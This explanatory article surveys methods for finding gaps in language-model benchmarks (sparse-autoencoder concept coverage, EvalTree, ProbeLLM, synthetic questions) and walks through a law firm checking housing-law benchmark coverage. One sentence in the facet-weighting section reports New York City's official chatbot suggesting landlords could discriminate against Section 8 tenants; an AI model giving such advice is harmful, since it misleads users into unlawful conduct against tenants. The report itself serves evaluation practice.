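| Refusals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score for dates has halved, although the benchmark tests dates as well as before. A low score therefore means that a concept has a small share of the benchmark, not that it has too few items. For a group of benchmarks, the method averages a concept's scores, counting zero for any benchmark in which the concept never appears. A concept counts as missing if its average is practically zero, and as underrepresented if its average is in the lowest tenth of the rest. Any group of benchmarks, however good, will have underrepresented concepts by that definition.

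### What ten benchmarks left out

Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to ten benchmarks: four for reasoning and two each for factual accuracy, mathematics and social bias. Coverage was high for a few concepts and low for most. The ten best-covered concepts included "English Premier League football discussions, especially about Manchester teams" and a marker for the start of a new conversation or topic.

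Some unevenness is normal in any collection of text because some ideas come up far more often than others. The marker is probably active at the start of almost any text, so its high score doesn't show what the items test. The formula compares concepts only with one another. Comparing each concept's activation with its usual level in ordinary writing would correct for these normal differences.

The method found 314 missing concepts, about 1% of the dictionary. Several concern the assistant itself, such as explaining its limitations or why it needs more information, the skill the customer-service company overlooked. Others concern law, such as "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements". Staying professional when asked to role-play was among the concepts with the lowest coverage.

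These results are plausible, since none of the ten benchmarks was designed to test refusals or an assistant's account of itself. But the method may exaggerate the shortage, because for these benchmarks it was applied to the text of the items, while many of the missing concepts describe what an assistant is about to say. When Bohacek and colleagues analysed conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, they included the answers as well. Rejecting inappropriate requests was still among the worst-covered concepts, so the choice of text can't be the whole explanation. The shortage is in these benchmarks rather than the whole field. HarmBench, a standard test of harmful behaviour that the paper mentions, is not among the ten.

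There is some outside evidence for two findings that Bohacek and colleagues obtained using the internal concepts of another small model, Qwen3-4B. In SWE-bench, compilation and computer security were among the least covered concepts. None of the benchmark's 12 software projects is a compiler or a security project. That fits the finding but doesn't prove it, because a web framework can have security bugs too.

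In MMLU, the concept for Cuba almost never appeared together with the one for invasions and military conflict. This suggested that MMLU had no questions about the Cuban Missile Crisis. A keyword search and a manual review found none. Someone could have run the keyword search without an autoencoder, but only after thinking of the topic.

### Deciding which missing concepts matter

Every benchmark except Vectara, a test of factual accuracy, lacked at least 30% of the concepts. Most of these omissions are harmless. For example, WinoGrande tests pronoun resolution, so it doesn't need to cover regulatory compliance.

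Bohacek and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judge which concepts in the Llama dictionary could plausibly affect a model's score on each benchmark. The share of concepts it selected ranged from 4.9% for WinoGrande to 34.5% for Vectara. To find gaps in a benchmark, they gave Gemini the benchmark's definition and asked it to pick the missing concepts that were absolutely critical. One concept it picked for AGI Eval, a reasoning benchmark, was "The need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence". One it picked for LogicBench was mathematical and logical concepts in several languages, which is a gap only for someone who needs a multilingual test.

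This stage therefore relies again on a model's judgement of what matters. Gemini's task is easier than inventing variants of each skill, as a model did for BenchBrowser, because Gemini only has to recognise a relevant concept in an existing list. But it can still choose badly. Bohacek and colleagues inspected examples in a web tool they built, but don't report how often people agree with Gemini's choices.

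The paper acknowledges that the list can't include concepts the model lacks. The level of detail also matters, as it does in a list of skills or risks. One of the dictionaries has a separate concept for blocks of C# code, while another has only a broad one for "Code constructs or reserved keywords in programming languages". A team that writes Go could spot its gap only with a dictionary that separates Go from other languages.

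### Assigning failures to concepts

To look for model gaps, the method weights the model's marks by how active the concept is in each item:

performance score = Σ (mark × activation) / Σ activation

Suppose a concept has an activation of 4 in an item the model fails and 1 in an item it solves. The score is (0 × 4 + 1 × 1) / 5 = 0.2. The failed item counts for more because it involves the concept more.

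But the model may have failed that item for another reason. A concept that appears mostly in hard items will get a low score even if the model handles it well. Bohacek and colleagues leave this problem for future work. A failed item also lowers the scores of all the other concepts active in it. Adjusting the contrast of images was among Llama 3.1 8B's lowest-scoring concepts, although the model can't process images. The concept was active in editing scripts, tutorials and other text about images.

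Llama scored highest on concepts such as looping through sequences in code and expressing a commitment to help. It scored lowest on concepts such as dates, palindromes, the addition sign, intuitive understanding and "The assistant needs to politely reject or redirect inappropriate requests". Bohacek and colleagues see this as a bias towards agreeable, obedient behaviour. The evidence is weak, because the ten benchmarks hardly test refusals. The low score for the refusal concept must come mostly from other kinds of items that happened to activate it, so it doesn't show that Llama refuses badly.

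The paper includes one direct test of a suspected weakness. Qwen3-4B had a low score for the concept "Foreign languages, names". Bohacek and colleagues wrote a logic problem about two people and ran it ten times without names and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. The model answered correctly eight times without the names and three times with them. If the names made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur about 7% of the time. The test also used only one problem and had no version with names such as Tom and James, so it can't separate the effect of foreign names from that of names in general.

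The paper also compares its results with those of AutoDetect, a 2024 tool that uses three language models to write and grade questions in 116 categories. AutoDetect found weaknesses in Llama in 43 of them. Competency Gaps flagged 42 of these 43, which Bohacek and colleagues report as a 98% match. But it also flagged all 73 other categories, and a method that flags 115 of 116 categories will agree with almost any list of weaknesses. For Gemma 2 2B, a smaller Google model, Competency Gaps flagged all 116.

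### Would the same gaps appear again?

Bohacek and colleagues repeated the Llama analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the items. The scores varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.014 for performance and 0.025 for coverage. These figures somewhat understate the sampling error because any two runs share most of their items. For a simple average, this procedure gives about half the ordinary sampling error. A standard deviation of 0.025 is small compared with the average coverage score of 1, but not compared with the scores of the many concepts below 0.1.

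In another test, they removed the items most strongly linked to the 100 best concepts, and the median performance score fell by 0.6%. When they removed those linked to the 100 worst, it rose by 1.3%. These changes suggest that the calculation works as intended, but any score based on the marks would also fall without the successes and rise without the failures. A more demanding test would be to delete every item on a known topic and see whether the method identifies that topic as missing.

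The choice of dictionary matters more than the sample of items. When Bohacek and colleagues analysed Llama with a dictionary made for Gemma 2 2B, the score distribution and themes were similar, but the individual concepts differed. For example, "Explaining time requirements and duration" in one dictionary corresponded roughly to "Dates and numeric sequences" in the other.

Even two dictionaries for the same model can differ a lot. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. Dictionaries of 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their entries. Larger dictionaries seem to be less repeatable. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of entries with a match fell from 91.8% in a dictionary of 512 entries to 54.5% in one of 32,768. Finding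 very specific gaps requires a large dictionary, so more detailed results may be less repeatable.

Entries that change from one dictionary to the next may matter less than you would expect from their number. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that stable entries carry most of the information needed for the model's predictions. The unstable ones have little effect individually, and most respond to rare surface details of the text. A missing theme supported by many concepts, such as refusals, is therefore more believable than a single missing concept. The exact count of 314 would probably change with a new dictionary.

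Running the autoencoder takes only a few per cent more compute than running the model alone. It requires access to the model's internal numbers, which outsiders don't have for models such as Claude or GPT. Outsiders can still use an open model's dictionary to analyse the benchmark's items and combine the result with the closed model's scores. The gaps they find would then depend on what the open model can represent, and all five models in the paper are small.

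### Grouping items into a tree of skills

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, look for weaknesses without using a model's internals. Their method also needs no list of skills, because it builds one from the benchmark in four steps:

1. A language model describes the skill that each item requires, leaving out the item's specific content.
2. A second model computes an embedding for each description.
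3. A clustering program divides the items into groups, divides those groups again, and continues down to single items.
4. A language model names each branch by summarising the branches below it.

The tree shows differences that an average hides. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the items on counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those on geometry with trigonometry.

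To find weak branches, the program tests whether the model's success rate on each branch is significantly below a threshold the user sets. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the model solves 5 of the 20 items on a branch. A model with a true success rate of 50% would do that badly only about 2% of the time, so the branch fails the test. The program flags a branch only if its larger sub-branches fail too. If a model is good at basic arithmetic but bad at abstract algebra, the program should flag abstract algebra, not algebra as a whole.

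The same test explains why EvalTree can't find benchmark gaps. With a threshold of 50% and the usual 5% significance level, it couldn't flag a Go branch with fewer than five items even if the model failed them all. If the benchmark has no Go items, the tree has no Go branch. Someone could look for missing branches, but would have to think of Go first.

EvalTree's method for finding model gaps is better supported by evidence than that of Competency Gaps. Zeng and colleagues created artificial results for an imaginary model with ten known weaknesses, then checked how well the method recovered those weaknesses. It did better than two earlier methods in most comparisons. The researchers also used the weaknesses EvalTree flagged in Llama 3.1 8B to generate training data for that model. Training on this data improved its accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as training on data for mathematics in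 general.

Some flagged branches will still be false alarms, because the program runs many tests without correcting for their number. If the model's true success rate were exactly at the threshold on 200 branches, a test at the 5% level could flag up to ten of them by chance. Zeng and colleagues suggest allowing for this when choosing the threshold.

A branch can also be flagged because of the scoring rule. On a Chatbot Arena branch about ethical communication in sensitive situations, the small models Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4. Many requests on that branch were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. A company that wants its assistant to refuse such requests would be wrong to treat GPT-4's low rank as a weakness.

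Bohacek and colleagues ran EvalTree on MATH for their own five models, and it described the same model very differently from Competency Gaps. For a version of Llama 8B trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, EvalTree flagged skills such as working with the roots of polynomials and solving systems of linear equations. Competency Gaps flagged multi-digit numbers, C# code and numerical answers in boxes. A developer would know what to do about the polynomials, but the boxed answers are harder to act on because they are a way of writing results that could appear in any kind of problem. The advantage of Competency Gaps is that it uses the same concepts for every benchmark, while EvalTree builds a separate tree for each.

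### Writing new questions

Another way to look for untested skills is to have a language model write the questions. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), one model invents families of tasks, tries them on a second model and looks for surprising results. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) takes a more systematic approach, in which a model divides a field into skills and writes tasks for each. For mathematics, this produced 78 skills and more than 8,500 tasks. The program then tests only the most informative skills and estimates performance on the others from results on similar ones. A skill missing from the model's list would stay untested, just as with a list written by people.

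*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a search procedure to choose what to test next. It starts from items in an existing benchmark, or from a user's own prompts, and expands them in two ways. To explore broadly, it groups the questions it has already tried, shows a language model a typical one from each group, and asks for a question on a different topic. To explore a suspected weakness, it varies an existing question, for instance by changing a name or a quantity. The model that writes the questions can search the web and run Python to work out the correct answers.

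A formula balances promising topics against neglected ones:

priority = failure rate + β × √(ln(tries on the parent) / tries on the branch)

The parent is the point in the search where the branch starts, and β sets how much the search favours branches with few tries. Suppose β is 1 and the parent has had 20 tries. A branch with 9 failures in 15 tries scores 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.05. A branch with 1 failure in 3 tries scores 0.33 + 1.00 = 1.33, so the search tries the second branch next even though its failure rate is lower.

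Huang and colleagues grouped the failures by common error and did the same with failures on the existing benchmarks. The numbers in brackets give the number of failures in those groups, calculated from the average group size.

| Model | Groups from existing benchmarks | Groups from ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 (121) | 10 (108) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 (241) | 19 (239) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 (228) | 11 (149) |
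| Ministral 14B | 6 (150) | 18 (191) |

For three of the four models, ProbeLLM found no more failures than the benchmarks did, but its failures fell into far more groups. When Huang and colleagues mixed equal numbers of failures from both sources and grouped them again, only a small share of the groups contained failures from both. This is good evidence that the benchmarks had missed some kinds of failure.

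The failure rates are a poor guide to how often the model fails in everyday use, because the program looks for questions the model gets wrong. Some failures also come from mistakes in the questions. In a human check, about 94% of the answer keys were correct. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed about 42% of its questions, so if 6% of their keys were wrong, those errors could account for up to a seventh of its failures.

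The results also depend on which model writes the questions. GPT-5.2 failed 32% of the questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46% of those written by Llama 3.3 70B. These figures don't fit Huang and colleagues' conclusion that stronger question writers expose more failures, because Llama is not the stronger of the two. Llama may have written more faulty questions, and the human check can't rule this out because it has no separate results for each writer.

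A search that rewards novelty can also move away from what users need. As OpenAI's models improved, their remaining failures became more specialised. One group of GPT-5.2's failures involved hyperfine splitting, a detail of a technique for studying molecules. Few practitioners would count that weakness as a benchmark gap. Starting from a team's own prompts should keep the search closer to the team's work, at least at first.

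Other recent systems change their tasks in response to results, with different aims. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) uses new tasks to breed a varied collection of models. One language model makes existing tasks harder, easier or different, and another rejects those too similar to earlier ones. The system then discards tasks that no model can solve, since these may be impossible. That is sensible for breeding models, but it would also remove tasks that test a skill every model in the collection lacks. *EvoProbe* (2026) diagnoses where agents get stuck in cybersecurity tasks and uses this to write the next round of tasks, which was harder overall. It examines known weaknesses more closely rather than looking for untested skills, and people still have to review the tasks.

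ProbeLLM is limited to questions with a definite answer, so a judge only has to compare the model's answer with the key. It could look for untested topics in chemistry or Python, but not for most of what was missing from Llama's ten benchmarks, because there is no single correct way to ask a customer for more information or to explain why an assistant can't help. Huang and colleagues suggest that better-calibrated judges could extend the method to such cases, but they have not yet tried it.

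## How can someone check coverage before relying on a model?

Someone checking a benchmark only needs to find the gaps that matter for their intended use. This takes five steps: sampling real requests, sorting them into weighted facets, searching for benchmark items on each facet, reading some of those items, and recording which facets have enough items. Suppose a small law firm in California wants a model to answer tenants' questions about housing law.

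### From real requests to weighted facets

The firm takes a random sample of 200 requests from the past year's emails and web forms, removing the names but keeping the original wording. This sample still has a 13% chance of missing a problem that makes up 1% of requests, such as landlords changing the locks, so the staff should add any rare but serious problems they remember.

A firm without records could start from a public forum. In *Evaluating Tenant-Landlord Tensions Using Generative AI on Online Tenant Forums*, Chen, Ren and Thomas (2024) used GPT-4 to sort 4,303 posts from the Reddit group r/Tenant by topic. Utilities and deposits were the most common topics in all four states they compared. Rent increases came up often in California but rarely in New York, Florida or Texas, so a Californian firm using national figures would give rent increases too little weight. The posts end in April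 2023, and people who post on Reddit may have different problems from the firm's clients.

With only 200 requests, the staff can do the sorting themselves. In a check on 206 posts whose topic labels two people had agreed on, GPT-4's first choice matched the label only 69% of the time. It filed one tenant's objection to electronic locks under noise complaints.

The firm then weights each facet by how common it is and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Discrimination would get very little weight based on frequency alone, but errors there can be serious. New York City's official chatbot for business owners suggested landlords could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

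All the figures in this table are invented.

| Facet | Share of requests | Cost of an error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs and utilities | 30% | 1 | 15% |
| Deposits and fees | 30% | 1 | 15% |
| Eviction | 15% | 5 | 37.5% |
| Rent increases | 15% | 1 | 7.5% |
| Discrimination | 5% | 5 | 12.5% |
| Urgent cases to pass to a lawyer | 5% | 5 | 12.5% |

Each facet's weight is its share multiplied by its cost, divided by the sum of these products over all facets. For eviction, that is 0.15 × 5 / 2 = 37.5%. The costs are a matter of judgement, so the firm should also keep the plain shares. It needs the shares to estimate how often the model will be right, and the weights to decide which facets to test most thoroughly.

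### Finding and reading the items

A search for housing law should turn up Housing Statute QA, a benchmark from *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,853 yes/no questions with the statutes that support the answers, and another 9,297 without statutes. The questions come from a database of eviction laws, and the published samples cover matters such as whether a landlord can evict a tenant for endangering property. The firm can therefore expect many questions on eviction but may find few on deposits or repairs. The 6,853 questions with statutes cover more than 50 states and territories, an average of fewer than 140 each.

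The firm then reads some of the items. If it reads 20 at random, it has an 88% chance of seeing a problem that affects one item in ten. A lawyer reading Housing Statute QA would notice several things:

- The statutes are mostly from 2021, so some answers may be out of date.
- A model can get half the yes/no questions right by guessing.
- The questions are about what the law provides in general. A tenant is more likely to write "notice on my door, do I have to be out Friday?", and the model must then ask what kind of notice it is.

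The firm should also test its model with the same access to statutes that it will have in use, because that access can change the score. GPT-4o mini answered about 72% of the questions correctly when given statutes that a search had found, over 23 percentage points more than without them.

Suppose that after this reading the firm keeps 100 items on eviction and 10 on repairs but finds none on the other four facets. It then runs a model on the 110 items.

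| Facet | Usable items | Correct | 95% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction | 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% | Enough for a rough estimate |
| Repairs and utilities | 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% | Few |
| The other four | 0 | – | Unknown | None |

### How many items does a facet need?

The model scored 90% on both facets, but the result for repairs is consistent with a model that gets four in ten questions wrong. These intervals come from Wilson's formula, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend for small tests in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. With *n* items, a share *p* correct and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the limits are

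(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For nine correct out of ten, Wilson's formula gives (1.092 ± 0.267) / 1.384, or 60% to 98%. The more familiar formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 71% to 109%, even though accuracy can't exceed 100%. If the model got all ten right, the familiar formula would give an interval of zero width, implying that the model never fails, while Wilson's would give 72% to 100%. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, the familiar 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 items.

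The number of items needed depends on how accurate the model must be. If the firm would accept 80% accuracy, 90 correct answers out of 100 would be good evidence that the model meets the standard, but nine out of ten would not. A stricter standard requires many more items. To show with 95% confidence that the model is wrong less than 5% of the time, the firm would need 59 correct answers in a row (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). For an error rate below 1%, it would need 299.

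These calculations assume the items are independent, and some in Housing Statute QA are not. Its makers turned each multiple-choice question into several yes/no questions, one for each option. If the firm's 100 items came from 20 original questions, they could provide little more information than 20 independent items. Bowyer and colleagues found that ignoring such clusters makes intervals too narrow, and that the usual correction also fails on small tests. They provide free software for a Bayesian method that handles clusters better.

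### Reporting the untested share

To summarise the results, the firm might average the two scores, weighted by each facet's share of requests:

(0.15 × 90% + 0.30 × 90%) / 0.45 = 90%

This average leaves out 55% of the requests. A spreadsheet that skips blank cells will omit these requests without warning. Counting the untested facets as zero would also be wrong, because it would treat missing tests as poor performance by the model.

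The firm should report the untested share next to the score: "The model scored 90% on the facets tested, which make up 45% of requests. The other 55%, including discrimination and urgent cases, was not tested." If the 90% is accurate, the model's success rate on all requests could be anywhere from 40.5% to 95.5%, depending on how it performs on the untested facets. Those facets also account for 47.5% of the cost-based weight. The firm should also note that repairs make up two-thirds of the tested 45% and were tested with only ten items.

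### Four ways to deal with a gap

The firm can write new items from real requests. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) describes an example from the software company Pega. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that a model answers from documents found by a search.) An expert took questions that people had asked an internal assistant, kept the relevant and sensible ones, and corrected the assistant's answers. This produced 94 items that closely resemble actual use.

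The method has two weaknesses. Answer keys based on one model's answers may favour that model's phrasing, so the law firm should write its keys from scratch. Removing the odd questions makes the test easier than the job, so the firm should keep them. The main expense is expert time. At ten minutes per item, a lawyer would need about 33 hours for 50 items on each of the four untested facets.

Having a model generate items is much faster. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading benchmarks, DROP and CondaQA (which tests understanding of negation). After several rounds of improving the prompts, 89% of the DROP questions and 73% of the CondaQA questions followed the original rules. People still had to check them, and collecting 1,242 human answers to weed out ambiguous questions cost $1,744.

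The generated items were also easier for most models. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 74 out of 100 on a sample of the original DROP questions and 91 on the generated ones. When five models were ranked by how many groups of related questions they answered entirely correctly, Llama 3.3 70B came first on the original CondaQA and last on the generated version. Judging by the percentages, each version probably had only 43 or 44 groups, so part of that reversal may be chance.

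van Elburg and colleagues found a similar problem on four datasets. Generated and human-written questions mostly agreed on which search settings worked best, but often disagreed on which language model did. They compared only four settings and five models, so the evidence is limited. Still, the law firm would do better to use generated questions for adjusting its search of the statutes than for choosing a model.

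Asking a language model for harder questions may not help. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) had language models rate the difficulty of questions from a large reading and writing test. All of them struggled to identify the hard ones, and GPT 5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were for the people who took the test.

In a supervised trial, the model drafts answers to real requests rather than invented ones, and a lawyer checks each draft before the tenant sees it. The trial includes requests that nobody thought to put in a test, but rare topics take a long time to appear. If 5% of requests are about discrimination, the firm needs about 1,000 requests to get 50 on that topic.

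Alaska's court system manually checked its chatbot, AVA, before launch. AVA answers questions about probate, the legal process for distributing a dead person's estate. The team wrote 91 questions that users might ask, judged AVA's answers for accuracy and clarity, and had the developer improve them, according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers. After several rounds, the team kept 15 questions for continued checks. A consultant told NBC News that the project was meant to take three months but had taken well over a year and three months, according to Slashdot's *What Happened When Alaska's Court System Tried Answering Questions*.

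Fifteen questions can show that an update has broken something, but they cover very little. Even if AVA got all 15 right, the interval for its accuracy would run from 80% to 100%. The developer had also used the original 91 questions to improve the answers, so good results on them would be weak evidence of how well AVA would answer new questions.

The quickest option is to restrict what the model is used for. The Alaska Court System limits its chatbot to probate in Alaska, according to its *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* page. AVA doesn't give legal advice, predict outcomes or review documents, and each answer links to the court pages it relies on. The court keeps transcripts, which could supply real questions for later tests.

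A restriction leaves some people without an answer, and it works only if the model detects out-of-scope requests, so the law firm would have to test it with some. Disclaimers are even weaker because they don't remove the wrong answers. New York added disclaimers to its chatbot, improved some answers and apparently limited the questions it would take. The Markup reports that the new mayor still called it "functionally unusable" and that the city had taken it down by 4 February 2026.

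The law firm could reasonably combine these options. It could write 50 items each on deposits and rent increases and 40 more on repairs, which would take about 23 hours. It could send discrimination and urgent cases straight to a lawyer, once it has tested whether the model recognises them. The model probably gets between 6% and 17% of eviction questions wrong. This is a model gap, which more items would not fix, so the firm should choose a better model or have a lawyer check every eviction answer.

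### When test questions don't resemble users

Test questions written for one use can still misrepresent it, even when the customer helps write them. Klearman, Revutchi and Garg (2026), in *Coverage Not Averages*, describe a system that the AI company Scale built to search a customer's documents. Scale and the customer wrote the test questions together to reflect the intended use, and Scale improved the system until its score could hardly improve further. When people started trying the system in-house, they found that the test did not represent their real queries. The paper gives no figures for how much worse the system did on those queries.

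Klearman and colleagues then examined NFCorpus, a public benchmark for searching nutrition research. They divided its documents into 326 topics and found that about 30% of the queries concerned tumour biology, while many large topics had few queries or none. They wrote new queries for some of the neglected topics and used them to test three search methods. All three methods scored well on cancer cell lines, a previously untested topic (0.80 to 0.87), but showed a serious weakness on statistical methods, which had also been untested (0.34 to 0.48).

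The test questions for a production search system erred in the other direction. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) examines the Danish National Encyclopedia's system, where a model answers questions from about 240,000 articles and declines to answer if the search finds nothing. The system can have a language model expand each query before searching, or write an imaginary answer and look for articles that resemble it. Using the imaginary answer every time raised the average response time from 37 to 96 seconds.

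Hussain and Nielbo compared 1,000 real queries with three sets of 1,000 synthetic ones. Judging by the synthetic queries, over 90% of queries needed extra processing, but only 27.8% of the real ones did. Real users typed short phrases such as "Menneskets anatomi" (human anatomy), which ordinary keyword matching handles well. The synthetic queries averaged 10 to 20 words and used a wider vocabulary that matched the articles less directly, so they made the task look harder than it was. A team that relied on them would have added slow processing that most real queries didn't need.

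The contrast between 90% and 27.8% is probably exaggerated, because the two figures don't seem to measure the same thing. A real query counted as needing extra processing only if the best ordinary search found no articles. Judging by the paper's other figures, this search found articles for about 60% of the queries in one synthetic set, so only about 40% would have needed extra processing by the same rule. The 27.8% may also be too low, since the imaginary answer improved the result for about another 14% of real queries. The results come from one encyclopedia that gives no answer without sources, and they might differ for a system that lets the model answer from memory.

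Some of the benefit is clear regardless of the definition. When the system tried the ordinary search first and used extra processing only if that search found nothing, it responded 32% faster than when it generated an imaginary answer every time. An LLM judge also rated its answers slightly higher, at 4.08 out of 5 versus 3.94.

Synthetic questions made the task look too easy in van Elburg and colleagues' study and too hard in the Danish one, so subtracting a fixed number of points can't correct the scores. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) reports further differences between real and synthetic questions for a system that handles queries about class schedules and exam deadlines. Nearly half the real queries required live data or a refusal, while every synthetic question had an answer in the documents. Real users also asked about the same few pages repeatedly. Returning the five most requested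 pages for every question scored 0.545 on the real queries and 0.233 on the synthetic ones. A system can therefore earn part of a high score on real queries by favoring popular pages.

### What benchmark makers could publish

Most of the law firm's work was finding out what the items were about. A plan like the bar examiners', listing the number of items on each facet, would save every user that work. For Housing Statute QA, the most useful version would be a table with a row for each topic, such as notice periods or court fees, and a column for each state.

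The table should also give the number of original questions behind the items, so users don't mistake five versions of one question for five independent tests. For law and other subjects that change, each item needs the date on which its answer was correct. Benchmark makers should state whether each question came from a real user, an expert or a model, and whether anyone removed the vague or unanswerable ones.

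Makers could also publish each model's results by facet. *Coverage, Not Averages* (2026), the research paper behind Scale's account, does this for search systems. If a benchmark's makers publish none of this, users can fill in Liu and colleagues' worksheet themselves from the benchmark's paper and website. They can then ask the makers for any answer they can't find, such as how the makers selected the items, or check it by hand.
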